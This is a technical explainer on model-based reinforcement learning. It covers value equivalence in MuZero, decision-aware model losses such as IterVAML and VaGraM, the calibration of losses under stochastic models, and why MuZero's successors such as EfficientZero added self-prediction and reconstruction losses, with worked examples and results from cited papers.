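$$\lVert v_\pi-\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi^k v_\pi\rVert\;\le\;(\gamma^k+\gamma^n)\,\lVert v_\pi-v\rVert+\lVert\mathcal T_\pi^n v-\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi^k v\rVert$$

The bars stand for the largest error in any state. The left side is zero exactly when the model is proper value equivalent for $\pi$. The first term on the right is the error in the agent's current value estimates, and the second compares $n$ real steps with $k$ imagined ones.

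MuZero's loss improves both $v$ and the model. The value error before any imagined step trains $v$, and the value errors after imagined steps train the model. Grimm and colleagues use this to derive the upper limit mentioned earlier. They assume that the loss uses squared errors in reward and value, and that the value error in the worst state is at most a fixed multiple $g$ of the typical error. Then the square of the proper value-equivalence error for the agent's current policy is at most a constant $C$ times the average loss.

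The limit is high. With five imagined steps, $n=10$ and a discount of 0.997, their formula gives a $C$ of at least about 4,800, even with $g$ at its smallest possible value of 1. A loss of 0.01 would then guarantee only that the error is below about 7. In a game with dice, the loss can't reach zero even for a perfect model, because the sampled rewards vary. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that losses of this family can favour a wrong model if the model makes random predictions. MuZero avoids this problem because its model is deterministic.

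More important for planning, the bound covers only the agent's current policy, while the guarantee of an optimal plan requires all deterministic policies. An agent can't train on all of them, but it can keep some it has already used. Grimm and colleagues modified MuZero to store up to 128 past copies of the parts of its network that output policies and values, and trained the model to predict the values of those past policies too. Because the rewards came from the current policy, they used V-trace, a standard correction, to estimate what the old policies would have earned.

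They trained both versions on 57 Atari games for 500 million frames each, with three runs per game. The modified version had a higher median score relative to humans, and a test across the games' final scores gave $p=0.044$. In their table of scores, it did better in 32 games, worse in 21 and the same in four. Some differences were large. The score rose from about 152,000 to 572,000 in *Road Runner* and fell from 79,000 to 54,000 in *Wizard of Wor*. The overall improvement is what the theory predicts, but it is weak evidence for the theory because the $p$-value is close to the usual cut-off of 0.05, and extra prediction targets may help a network learn useful features whether or not they make its model right about more policies.

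### When the model is only roughly right

A trained network can't be expected to achieve exact equivalence, so Grimm, Barreto and Singh (2022), in *Approximate Value Equivalence*, allow each update to be wrong by up to $\epsilon$. Their simplest result is that if the model's value for every policy is within $\epsilon$ of the truth, then the policy that is best under the model falls short of the real optimum by at most $2\epsilon$. This is because the model's value can be up to $\epsilon$ too high for that policy and up to $\epsilon$ too low for the truly optimal one.

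Usually the agent knows only how well the model does on $k$-step updates of estimated value functions. If the estimates are within $\epsilon_{\text{approx}}$ of the true values for all policies, and the updates are within $\epsilon$, the loss from planning in the model is at most

$$\frac{2\,(\epsilon+2\gamma^k\epsilon_{\text{approx}})}{1-\gamma^k}$$

In the lamp world, where the best possible value is 10, the loss is at most 2 if one-step updates are accurate to within 0.1 and the value estimates are perfect. If the value estimates are also off by 0.1, the limit rises to 5.6. With the same value error, five-step updates accurate to within 0.1 lower the limit to 1.07, but that accuracy is harder for a model to achieve over five steps than over one.

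These limits can be very pessimistic. Suppose a robot always presses, except that it moves when it is at the door under a blue lamp. Starting at the door under a red lamp, it earns 1 twice, then presses at the bench forever and earns nothing more, so the real value is 1.9. The frozen-lamp model gives 10. Because of this error of 8.1, the first result's limit on the loss is at least 16.2. That is more than any policy could lose, and planning with the frozen-lamp model actually loses nothing.

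Adding more functions can also make planning worse when the model is small. A larger set covers more of what the planner may need, but a small model then fits each function less well. Grimm and colleagues tested this in their 2022 paper, using Four Rooms, models of varying capacity, and between 1 and 19 functions with random values. Some of the low-capacity models planned better when trained on fewer functions.

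### The reward stays the same throughout

Proper value equivalence matches average returns, so it suits an agent whose only goal is a high average return. Suppose one action pays 0 or 2 with equal probability, and a model replaces this with a certain payment of 1. If nothing else depends on the outcome, every policy keeps its value, but a risk-averse agent using the model can't distinguish this action from one that always pays 1. More generally, *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that, among risk measures, a proper value-equivalent model supports exact planning only for those that depend on the expected return alone.

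All the results on value equivalence above also assume a single, fixed reward function. The reward is part of the Bellman operator, and it determines both the values and which policies are optimal. *VPFlow* (2026), a method for learning to reach goals from recorded data, makes this dependence explicit by treating two predicted states as equivalent with respect to a goal if they have the same value for that goal. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inverting the Bellman Equation* that in a maze with a single goal, the optimal value of a square depends only on its distance from the goal, so the values don't distinguish between squares that are equally far away. Values for a wider range of goals can supply the missing information.

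A model that gives the right value for every policy under one reward can still give wrong values under another. The robot with the broken button has only one policy, and the model in which it never moves values that policy correctly. But if the designers rewarded the robot for being at the bench instead, the same dynamics would give the bench a value of 10, when its true value is 5.26.

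## How else can a model be fitted to decisions, and do the losses work?

Value equivalence defines which model errors are harmless, but to train a model, an agent needs a loss it can compute from data. Researchers have designed several losses for this purpose, including MuZero's, under the name decision-aware model learning.

All of these methods address objective mismatch, the problem that a more accurate model is often no better for control. Trained models differ in many ways at once, so comparing them doesn't show what causes the mismatch. *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) isolated one cause by holding the size of the error fixed and changing only where it occurred.

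### Equal errors, unequal plans

Wang and colleagues' test world is an 8-by-8 grid in which an agent has to pick up a key, open a door and walk to a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state. The six that matter are the coordinates of the agent and of the key, whether the agent is carrying the key, and whether the door is open. The other six are a colour that stays fixed for the whole episode, a bit that flips at every step, and the coordinates of two objects that move at random. Most of the models were the true rules plus noise, with separate amounts of noise chosen for the relevant and the irrelevant numbers. For the main comparison, they gave each of these models to a planner that tried all 256 sequences of four actions.

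A model with noise only in the irrelevant numbers had a total error of 0.151, and the agent reached the goal in 97% of episodes, as often as with a perfect model. A model with much more noise in the relevant numbers had nearly the same total error, 0.152, but the agent reached the goal in 37% of episodes. Across 55 models, 48 built this way and 7 trained networks, the rank correlation with success was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for error in the relevant numbers alone. A correlation of −1 would mean that more error always went with less success.

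This result is partly due to the experiment's design. The planner scored the end of each sequence with a table of optimal values that uses only the relevant numbers, so noise in the others could not affect the scores. A learned value network might be sensitive to that noise. The experiment shows that the two measures of error can differ this much, but doesn't establish how much they usually differ.

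Wang and colleagues also tried a second task in the same world, in which the colour determined which of two squares was the goal and which was a hazard. They compared a model with noise on the colour to one with noise on the flipping bit. Both succeeded 97% of the time in the first task. In the second, success fell to 82% with the noisy colour but stayed at 97% with the noisy bit, even though the model with the noisy colour had the smaller total error (0.310 against 0.333).

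So a single accuracy score can't rank models for every task. Yu and colleagues reach the same conclusion from value equivalence, and propose that anyone who offers a model as a basis for decisions should declare a "decision contract" listing the tasks, policies, available actions, time horizon and intended use. The use matters because comparing a few given policies is less demanding than searching for new ones, since a search tends to find the model's errors. A direct check is to optimise a policy inside the model and compare its predicted return with its actual return. Yu and colleagues looked at roughly forty recent works on models for control and related uses, and found essentially none that reported the gap between the two returns.

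### Measuring errors in value

Farahmand and others proposed value-aware model learning in 2017. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026), a survey, gives the loss for one state and action as

$$\sup_{v\in\mathcal V}\Big|\mathbb E_{s'\sim p}[v(s')]-\mathbb E_{s'\sim\tilde p}[v(s')]\Big|^2$$

where $p$ is the real dynamics, $\tilde p$ is the model and $\mathcal V$ is a set of possible value functions. The supremum picks out the function in the set for which the model's error is worst. For the frozen-lamp model, the loss for pressing is zero if $\mathcal V$ contains only functions of position, and 1 if we add a function that is 1 for blue and 0 for red.

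With a large enough set $\mathcal V$, the loss becomes a more ordinary measure of prediction error. If $\mathcal V$ contains every function that changes by at most $C$ per unit of distance between states, the loss is $C^2$ times the square of the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance we would have to move probability to turn the predicted distribution into the real one. The designers' choice of distance between states then determines what the model keeps. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a two-fingered gripper can tolerate a small error in a block's position in one direction, but an equal error in the perpendicular direction makes it miss the block. Ordinary distance penalises both errors equally, so the designers have to choose a distance that weights them differently.

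The iterative version, IterVAML, which Farahmand published in 2018, replaces the whole set with the agent's current value estimate $v$:

$$\Big|\mathbb E_{s'\sim\tilde p}[v(s')]-\mathbb E_{s'\sim p}[v(s')]\Big|^2$$

The agent fits the model to the current $v$, uses the model to compute a better $v$, and fits the model again. If the loss is zero everywhere, the model gives the right Bellman update for $v$, assuming the rewards are right too. In the lamp world, an agent that starts with $v=0$ everywhere has zero loss with any model. After one update, $v$ differs between the door and the bench. From then on, the model has to predict position and never has to predict the lamp.

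### Gradients and groupings

IterVAML accepts any prediction that has the right value. In a corridor with a goal in the middle, a model could put the agent two squares to the left of the goal when it is really two squares to the right, and the loss would be zero. VaGraM, which Voelcker, Liao and others published in 2022, keeps the prediction closer to the real next state by using a squared error in each coordinate, weighted by the squared slope of the value function there:

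$$\sum_i\left(\frac{\partial v}{\partial s'_i}\right)^2(\hat s'_i-s'_i)^2$$

Here $\hat s'$ is the predicted next state and $s'$ the real one. If the value rises by 10 for every metre the robot gets closer to the door, an error of 0.1 metres along that line adds $(10\times0.1)^2=1$ to the loss. If the value doesn't depend on how bright the room is, an error in brightness adds nothing. VaGraM therefore keeps the coordinates that affect the value and discards the rest. However, the slope describes the value only locally. It is zero at the top of a peak, so the loss there would be zero even for an error big enough to put the robot over a cliff.

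Other methods start from the policy gradient, the direction in which to change a policy's parameters to increase its return. Voelcker and colleagues mention one by D'Oro and others that gives more weight to the recorded transitions with more influence on this gradient, and another by Abachi and others that builds the gradient into the model's loss. If the aim is only to get the gradient right, the model has to keep the differences between actions, but it can discard anything that affects all actions in a state equally. Suppose a model overestimates the value of both "move" and "press" at the bench by 3. IterVAML would penalise this error, but it doesn't affect which action the policy should choose more often there. But the gradient depends on the current policy, so a model that was good enough for an earlier policy may not be good enough after the policy changes.

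Bisimulation groups states instead of weighting errors. It puts two states together if every action gives the same reward in both and leads to the same groups with the same probabilities. A distance between states makes this a matter of degree. In the version that Zhu and colleagues give, it is the solution of

$$d(s_1,s_2)=\max_a\Big[(1-\gamma)\,|r(s_1,a)-r(s_2,a)|+\gamma\,W_d\big(p(\cdot\mid s_1,a),\,p(\cdot\mid s_2,a)\big)\Big]$$

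where $W_d$ is the Wasserstein distance computed with $d$ itself. The optimal values of two states differ by at most $d/(1-\gamma)$. In the lamp world, being at the door with a red lamp and being at the door with a blue one are at distance 0, so a model can merge them. The door and the bench are at distance 1, which allows their values to differ by 10. Their optimal values differ only by 1, but a robot that always presses does earn 10 from the door and nothing from the bench. Bisimulation keeps every difference that some sequence of actions could turn into a difference in reward, and discards the others. It would keep the two squares in the corridor apart, because walking left reaches the goal from only one of them.

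### Why random predictions cost extra

An agent usually can't compute the averages in the IterVAML loss, so it uses samples. In their 2025 paper, Voelcker and colleagues show that this causes trouble, and that the same trouble affects a whole family of losses that includes MuZero's:

$$\mathcal L_{m,b}=\mathbb E\Big[\big(v(\hat s^{(m)})-\mathcal T_\pi^b\,v_{\text{tar}}(s^{(m)})\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $\hat s^{(m)}$ is the state after $m$ imagined steps and $s^{(m)}$ is the state after $m$ real ones. The target adds up the next $b$ real rewards and then uses $v_{\text{tar}}$, a copy of the value function held fixed during training. With $b=0$, the loss is the sampled form of IterVAML. When $m$ and $b$ are both at least 1, it is MuZero's value loss. With $m=0$, there is no model, and the loss is the ordinary model-free one.

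A loss computed from samples is a stand-in for the loss the designers want to minimise. It is calibrated if minimising it always solves the original problem exactly when the agent can represent an exact solution. The losses in this family are uncalibrated when the model's predictions are stochastic.

Suppose the next state is worth 0 or 10 with equal chance. The true model also predicts 0 or 10 with equal chance, but it flips its own coin. Half the time the prediction matches reality and the squared error is 0, and half the time it is 100, for an average of 50. A model that always predicts a state worth 5 is off by 5 every time, so its average is 25. The true model pays a penalty of 25 for being random. In general, if the value of the next state has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ in reality, and mean $\tilde\mu$ and variance $\tilde\sigma^2$ in the model, the average loss for $b=0$ is

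$$(\tilde\mu-\mu)^2+\tilde\sigma^2+\sigma^2$$

The first term is the error that IterVAML is meant to measure. The middle term is the extra penalty, which favours overconfident models. The last term doesn't depend on the model, so it doesn't affect which model minimises the loss.

The model that always predicts 5 still has the correct mean, so it gives the correct Bellman update. The loss fails when no state has the mean value. Suppose every possible next state is worth 0 or 10, and the chance of 10 is 60%. The true model has an average loss of 48, while a model that always predicts 10 has an average loss of 40. Minimizing the loss would therefore select the second model, which predicts a value of 10 when the expected value is 6.

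Averaging $k$ sampled predictions before comparing them with reality reduces the penalty to $\tilde\sigma^2/k$. In the example, the best model under a four-sample loss would give the state worth 10 a probability of about 63%, which is much closer than 100% to the correct 60%. Voelcker and colleagues remove the remaining penalty by estimating the variance from the samples and subtracting $\tilde\sigma^2/k$ from the loss. This needs at least two samples, which are easy to get because the randomness is in the model and the agent can run the model as often as needed. A similar problem in model-free learning is harder to fix because it would take two independent samples from the environment.

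MuZero also uses its loss to train the value function, and the correction isn't enough for that. In the earlier example, two states are equally likely, one worth 10 and the other worth 0. Even if the agent has a perfect model, when it imagines the good state, the real state is the bad one half the time, and vice versa, so the average target for each state is 5. Subtracting the variance makes the average over the two states right, but doesn't guarantee the right value for each. Voelcker and colleagues therefore recommend training the model with the corrected IterVAML loss and the value function with a standard one.

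Their results for each case are:

| Model | Environment | IterVAML | MuZero | Model-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Deterministic | Calibrated | Calibrated | Calibrated |
| Deterministic | Random | Calibrated | Calibrated | Calibrated |
| Random | Deterministic | Uncalibrated, but fixable | Uncalibrated for values | Calibrated |
| Random | Random | Uncalibrated, but fixable | Uncalibrated for values | Calibrated |

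Only the model's randomness matters, whatever the environment is like. The original MuZero predicts a single latent state that represents both outcomes, and the correct value for that state is 5.

Voelcker and colleagues prove that a deterministic model can match the average value of the next state in a random world, for one step, if the states form a connected space without gaps and the dynamics, the encoding and the value function are all continuous. That average must lie between the lowest and the highest value of any state. Since the value function is continuous and the space has no gaps, some state has exactly the average value, and the model can predict that state. For example, if a coin toss sends a robot to one end of a corridor, where the value is 0, or to the other end, where it is 10, the model can predict a position in between where the value is 5. The robot never lands there,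 so a second imagined step would start from the wrong place, and the proof doesn't cover it.

### How the losses perform

Voelcker and colleagues first tested the correction on randomly generated problems with 50 states, where they could compute the true values. They varied how random the environment was and how much the model could represent. The correction made no difference to IterVAML in nearly deterministic environments. It helped in more random ones, where corrected IterVAML reliably gave the most accurate values, ahead of a model fitted by maximum likelihood. The uncorrected MuZero-style loss did badly even in deterministic environments, because the models' predictions were very random at the start of training.

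They then trained agents on seven tasks that involved controlling a simulated humanoid or dog. On the humanoid, the correction clearly improved the MuZero-style loss but made less difference to IterVAML. On the dog, it made little difference to either loss. Random models did better than deterministic ones on the dog, even though the simulator is deterministic, while deterministic models with the IterVAML loss did best on the humanoid. The theory predicts that the correction will help the MuZero-style loss, but it doesn't explain why random models did better on the dog and deterministic ones on the humanoid. Voelcker and colleagues suggest that random models make it harder for the value function to exploit the model's mistakes.

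A simpler way to fit a model to decisions is to decide which parts of the state matter and give errors in those parts more weight. This lowered the success rate when Wang and colleagues trained networks on recorded data from their grid world. The agent reached the goal in 75% of episodes with equal weights, 35% with more weight on the relevant numbers, and 4% with the irrelevant numbers left out of the loss. That last model had the smallest error in the relevant numbers of all seven models. Wang and colleagues attribute its poor result to imagined states that drifted away from anything in the training data, because the network still took all twelve numbers as input. Giving extra weight to rare but crucial events, picking up the key and opening the door, led to 79% success, but the variation between runs is too large to count this as an improvement over 75%.

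Among these seven networks, neither total error nor relevant error predicted success. The high correlation across all 55 models comes almost entirely from those with artificial noise. These results don't test a value-aware loss directly, but they show that a model can predict the relevant quantities very accurately on recorded data and still be useless for planning.

Value-aware losses have also had a reputation for instability. Lovatto and others in 2020, and the VaGraM paper in 2022, reported that IterVAML performed poorly or diverged. Voelcker, Ahmadian and colleagues (2023), in *λ-models*, traced much of this to the models used with it, which predicted the next state in the environment's own coordinates. A value function can be very steep in those coordinates, so a small change in the prediction can cause a large change in the loss. When the network first learned a latent state, as in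 MuZero, IterVAML performed about as well as MuZero's loss. The latent state also helped an agent trained without a value-aware loss, so it seems to help in general, not only with IterVAML.

A second complaint is that these losses give the model too little to learn from until the agent finds some reward, which may be part of MuZero's trouble with *Montezuma's Revenge*. The usual remedy is to add a self-prediction loss, which the model can learn from before the value estimates are accurate. The two papers by Voelcker and colleagues differ on how much IterVAML needs this loss. Without it, IterVAML diverged on the more complex tasks in the 2023 paper, while in the 2025 paper it remained stable but learned almost nothing on the humanoid.

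## Why did MuZero's successors add self-prediction and reconstruction losses?

MuZero's best Atari scores took more than ten years of play per game. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, tested it on Atari 100k, a benchmark that limits an agent to 100,000 steps, or about two hours of play, in each of 26 games. Its mean score was 0.562, where 1 is the level of a human with two hours of practice. Their own agent, EfficientZero, which is MuZero with three changes, scored 1.943. The most important change was a self-prediction loss, which trains the model to predict a next latent state that matches the encoding of the next real observation.

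### A shortage of things to learn from

MuZero's model learns from rewards, values and policies, and Ye and colleagues argue that these don't provide enough information when data are scarce. The reward is a single number that is nearly always zero in many games. The value target is also a single number, and it is noisy because it relies on the network's own estimates. The policy target comes from a search that uses the model, so it can't be very good while the model is bad.

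The next latent state is a far richer target. In EfficientZero it has 2,304 numbers (64 for each cell of a 6-by-6 grid), and every step of play supplies a new one, whether or not the agent scores. The loss uses it as follows:

1. As in MuZero, $h$ encodes the current observation as $s_t$, and $g$ predicts the next latent state $\hat s_{t+1}$ from $s_t$ and the action.
2. When the next observation arrives, $h$ encodes it as $s_{t+1}$.
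3. A small network $P_1$ maps both latent states to vectors of 1,024 numbers. A second small network $P_2$ then adjusts the predicted one.
4. The loss is the negative cosine similarity of the two results, which is lowest when they point in the same direction:

$$-\cos\big(P_2(P_1(\hat s_{t+1})),\;\mathrm{sg}(P_1(s_{t+1}))\big)$$

The "sg" stands for stop-gradient, which means training treats the real encoding as a fixed target and changes only the prediction. EfficientZero compares encodings, not pixels, at each of five imagined steps. It gives this loss a weight of 2, against 1 for the policy loss and 0.25 for the value loss.

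The other two changes deal with rewards and old data. EfficientZero predicts the total reward over several steps instead of the reward at each step. In *Pong*, for example, it is easy to see that a player will miss the ball but hard to tell at which step the opponent will score. Because the rewards recorded in older games came from an outdated policy, EfficientZero uses fewer of them in training and reruns the search from an earlier state.

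### What the ablations show

Ye and colleagues removed one change at a time:

| Version | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero | 1.943 | 1.090 |
| Without total-reward prediction | 1.482 | 0.552 |
| Without the correction for old data | 1.475 | 0.836 |
| Without the self-prediction loss | 0.881 | 0.340 |
| MuZero | 0.562 | 0.227 |

These scores date from 2021 and are now useful mainly for comparing versions. The version without self-prediction keeps the other two changes, so the self-prediction loss accounts for the rise in the mean from 0.881 to 1.943, but not for the whole gap between MuZero and EfficientZero. A few games can dominate the mean (*Breakout* alone supplies more than a quarter of EfficientZero's), but removing self-prediction reduced the median even more steeply and lowered the score in 21 of the 26 games. The score rose slightly in four of the others.

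To see what the loss had changed, Ye and colleagues froze the trained networks and used a decoder to turn latent states back into images. The decoder could reconstruct the current image well from its encoding whether or not the model had been trained with the loss, but it could reconstruct future images from predicted states only if the model had.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The decoder seems to have been trained on encodings of real images, and without the loss, nothing makes the predicted states represent information in the same way. A decoder trained on predicted states might have recovered more. Ye and colleagues describe the difference as a shift between the two kinds of latent state, which is compatible with the predicted states still containing the information.

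### Levels the agent has never seen

Atari 100k trains and tests agents on the same games. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) used Procgen, a set of 16 games in which a program generates the levels. Agents trained on 500 levels for 30 million frames and then played new levels. The maximum score is 1.

MuZero scored 0.50. A model-free agent with a similar network scored 0.36, and it rose to 0.45 when it also had to learn a value-equivalent model, even though it never planned with that model. Anand and colleagues then gave MuZero one of three extra losses:

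- A reconstruction loss, for redrawing the observation, brought the score to 0.57. They added the error of the worst pixel to the average error, so that the model couldn't ignore small objects.
- A contrastive loss brought it to 0.63. It trains the model to pick out the encoding of the real future observation from a set of wrong ones.
- A self-prediction loss brought it to 0.64.

The gain depended on how many levels the agents had trained on:

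| Training levels | MuZero | With reconstruction | With contrastive loss | With self-prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Unlimited | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

Agents trained on 10 levels all did well on those levels but badly on new ones, and the extra losses could provide little information about unseen levels. With 100 or more levels, every extra loss helped. The ranking of the three losses is much less certain, because most results outside the 500-level row come from a single run. Even at 500 levels, results with reconstruction ranged from 0.54 to 0.75 across runs.

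The results also varied widely between games. At 500 levels, the average gain from self-prediction came entirely from five games, and scores in the others fell on average. With self-prediction, the score rose from 0.17 to 0.91 in *Plunder* but fell from 0.77 to 0.41 in *Dodgeball*.

Anand and colleagues also decoded latent states, using a decoder that trained alongside the agent without influencing it. In *Chaser*, the decoder could recover the character's exact position from plain MuZero's latent state at the current step, but not from the state predicted five steps ahead. With the reconstruction loss, it could recover both. They found plain MuZero's failure surprising because the task requires the character's position, and value equivalence suggests that a model can learn what the task requires without learning the rest. They conclude that in complicated environments it may be hard to learn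 even the task-relevant dynamics from reward alone.

However, reconstruction left the median score in *Chaser* at 0.24, while self-prediction raised it to 0.89. Unless the decoded images came from an unusually good run, playing well required more than a model that could place the character correctly.

### Where the loss helps little

*LightZero* (Niu, Pu and colleagues, 2023) compared MuZero with and without EfficientZero's self-prediction loss in a wider range of environments. The loss improved results in five of six Atari games and was critical in *Pong*, but it made little difference in *Ms. Pac-Man*. It gave only a small advantage in a simulated moon landing, where the agent observes a short list of numbers instead of an image. In tic-tac-toe it didn't help, and with one training method it slowed early learning.

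In tic-tac-toe, the predicted and real latent states also became less similar during training. Their cosine similarity fell from 0.78 to 0.66, while in *Pong* it rose from 0.88 to 0.99. Niu and colleagues point out that consecutive boards differ in only one square, which may make this loss a poor fit. The usual targets may also be informative enough, since every game ends with a result within nine moves. Tic-tac-toe is too small for this result to be strong evidence about Go, but MuZero reached AlphaZero's level at board games without any such loss.

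The opposite case is a maze-like task in which the agent gets no reward until it reaches the goal. There, MuZero came close to the best possible score with self-prediction and made no real progress without it. EfficientZero has the same loss but also failed, probably because total reward is harder to predict when rewards are so rare. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) found that, for a different agent, self-prediction was likewise crucial in some environments and harmful in others. It conjectures that the loss helps a network retain information when the reward provides little.

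### Why the latent state doesn't collapse

Self-prediction has an obvious flaw. If the encoder gives every observation the same latent state, the next latent state is perfectly predictable and the loss is as low as it can be, but the model knows nothing. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out why this usually doesn't happen. They studied a simple version in which each state $x$ has a row of $k$ numbers, $\phi(x)$, and a matrix $P$ predicts the next row:

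$$\mathbb E\,\lVert \phi(x)P-\phi(y)\rVert^2$$

Here $y$ is the state that follows $x$ under a fixed policy. Two features of training prevent collapse. The predictor $P$ must learn faster than the encoder, so that it is always close to the best predictor for the current encoding, and the encoder must treat $\phi(y)$ as a fixed target.

Suppose the lamp robot with the broken button, which only walks back and forth, has a single number as its latent state: 1 at the bench and 0.5 at the door. The best predictor multiplies the current number by 0.8. It predicts 0.8 from the bench, where the target is 0.5, and 0.4 from the door, where the target is 1. With the targets held fixed, the gradient moves the bench's number down in proportion to 0.24 and the door's up in proportion to 0.48. For a very small update, the sum of the two numbers' squares doesn't change, because $1\times(-0.24)+0.5\times0.48=0$.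 If training moved the targets as well, the same calculation would give $1\times(-0.84)+0.5\times0.78=-0.45$, and the sum of squares would shrink.

In general, the errors of the best linear predictor are uncorrelated with the encoding, since otherwise a better predictor could use the correlation to reduce them. The encoder's update is made from those errors, so it can rotate the encoding but can't shrink it. In matrix form, if $\Phi$ has rows $\phi(x)$, then $\Phi^\top\Phi$ stays constant.

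The example also shows a limit of the guarantee, since both numbers converge to 0.79, which isn't zero but doesn't distinguish the bench from the door. With more latent numbers, only one dimension can be uninformative in this way, because training can't make the others copies of it.

As for the remaining dimensions, Tang and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, training moves the encoding towards the main directions of the transition matrix. These are the quantities most predictable from one step to the next, which need not be the useful ones. If the lamp robot (with a working button) chooses its actions by coin toss, neither its next position nor the next colour is predictable, but every action changes exactly one of them. Whether the state is one of "door and red" or "bench and blue" therefore flips at every step, which makes it the most predictable quantity apart from a constant.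 With two latent numbers, the loss favours encoding this quantity, though it reveals neither the position nor the colour. The problem disappears if the predictor also receives the action, as in EfficientZero, because position and colour are then both predictable.

The theorem assumes that transitions are equally likely in both directions, and even then it doesn't guarantee that training finds the best encoding. But keeping the targets fixed also seems to help in real networks. In *Bridging State and History Representations*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024) trained agents whose latent states had 50 numbers on simulated walking and running tasks. When gradients could flow into the targets, the latent states used far fewer than 50 independent dimensions, and the agents earned less reward. Many systems compute the targets with a slowly updated copy of the encoder, which Murphy describes as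 a frozen target network.

### How much each loss requires

Ni and colleagues also arrange encodings by how much they have to contain:

| The encoding must be enough to predict | Does the lamp robot need the colour? |
|---|---|
| The optimal value of every action | No |
| The reward and its own next state | No |
| The reward and the next observation | Yes, if the camera shows the lamp |

An encoding that meets the requirement in one row also meets those in the rows above it, but not necessarily those below. For example, with a discount of 0.9, a state that gives a reward of 9 immediately and a state that gives a reward of 10 one step later both have a value of 9. An encoding that merges them can give the right values but can't predict the reward.

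The second row describes EfficientZero. An encoding of position alone satisfies that row's condition, because the next position depends only on the current position and the action. So self-prediction, at its optimum, allows the same omissions as the bisimulation methods described earlier. Ni and colleagues prove that an agent can learn such an encoding without a separate reward loss. If the encoding gives the right optimal values and predicts its own next state, the reward is the action's value minus the discounted value of the next state. Pressing at the door has a value of 10 and leads to a state with a value of 10, so the reward must be $10-0.9\times10=1$.

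In their experiments, the best loss depended on the task. As they added random noise to the observations, up to 256 dimensions, agents that predicted observations got worse faster than agents that predicted latent states. The model-free agents did worst, although they didn't have to predict the noise. In 20 grid-world tasks with rare rewards and clean observations, predicting observations worked best, followed by predicting latent states.

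Voelcker, Kastner and colleagues (2024) reach a related conclusion in *When does Self-Prediction help?* from a mathematical analysis of linear models. Self-prediction is useful as an addition to value learning, while reconstruction can provide better features when it is the only loss. This fits the theory, since an agent has more to gain from reconstructing its observations when no reward shapes its latent state.

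### Systems with and without reconstruction

Dreamer, a series of agents by Danijar Hafner and others, trains its latent state to reconstruct the observation and predict the reward, then trains a policy on imagined experience. TD-MPC2, a planning agent for continuous control, has no decoder. It learns to predict rewards, values and its own next latent state, as does its predecessor TD-MPC, which Ni and colleagues group with EfficientZero. In the lamp world, a Dreamer agent would therefore have to represent the lamp, unlike a TD-MPC2 agent.

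Dreamer's approach does not need reconstruction. *MInCo* (2025) cites variants without it, including Dreaming and DreamerPro. One reason to drop it is that real images contain a lot that has nothing to do with the agent. Evidence for this comes from systems that learn from videos without action labels and must infer a code for each action. *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (2025) explains that reconstruction forces this code to describe every changing pixel, including a video playing in the background, and replaces reconstruction with prediction in latent space. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026) likewise finds that reconstruction leaks irrelevant information from the next frame into the code.

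Self-prediction has become standard among MuZero's descendants. UniZero, the transformer version, trains on errors in value, policy, reward and next latent state, with a stop-gradient on the last. *One Model for All Tasks* (Pu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) extended it to ScaleZero, a single network for many games. When UniZero was trained on eight Atari games at once, it mastered *Pong*, but its performance in *Seaquest* improved and then collapsed. ScaleZero sends different inputs through different parts of the network, which reduces interference between games. On the 26 Atari games it had a mean score of 0.39, against 0.38 for 26 separate UniZero agents and 0.31 for one UniZero agent trained on all of them. ScaleZero therefore matches separate agents with one network, though its scores are far below EfficientZero's.

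Systems from 2026 still use both kinds of loss. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026), another multi-task design, reconstructs the image and trains its latent state to identify the current task. *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) combines self-prediction with prediction of the next observation and short-term value. It places a small network between the shared representation and the self-prediction loss so that the loss constrains the representation less directly.

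### Faster learning or extra knowledge?

Perhaps the extra losses only speed up the learning of things the task requires anyway. That would explain why they matter much more in two hours of Atari than in tic-tac-toe. It also fits the Procgen result, where MuZero with the contrastive loss matched plain MuZero's final score in a third of the frames. *Predictive Auxiliary Objectives in Deep RL Mimic Learning in the Brain* reports that predictive losses are particularly helpful when a network's resources are limited, whereas small networks should suffer most if the losses mainly filled them with surplus detail.

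For reconstruction, though, this can't be the whole story, because it penalises a model for getting the lamp wrong however long training lasts.

Self-prediction is a less clear case, but it probably adds some knowledge that the task doesn't need, mostly about things that are easy to predict. A model can minimize the self-prediction loss without representing the lamp. But an encoder usually starts with random weights, so its latent states contain some information about almost everything in the image. In plain MuZero, the dynamics function doesn't have to predict information that doesn't affect rewards, values or policies. With self-prediction, it has to predict whatever the encoder happens to keep. The encoder could lower the loss by dropping the lamp, but only slightly if the lamp is easy to predict.

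A self-prediction loss also gives the model a source of gradients other than the reward. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the model can then learn from the ladders and the skull even before the agent first scores, though the reward still influences which parts of the game the agent visits.

The Procgen results don't show how much of the added knowledge is surplus. Agents with the extra losses generally did better on new levels than plain MuZero agents that had done equally well in training, so they had learned something that the training scores didn't reflect. But the new levels have the same kind of reward, and a detail that is irrelevant in 500 training levels may matter in a new one. Changing the reward would be more informative, and when Anand and colleagues did this with a simulated robot arm, the extra losses gave no consistent benefit.

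## What do the internal states of AlphaZero and MuZero encode beyond what winning requires?

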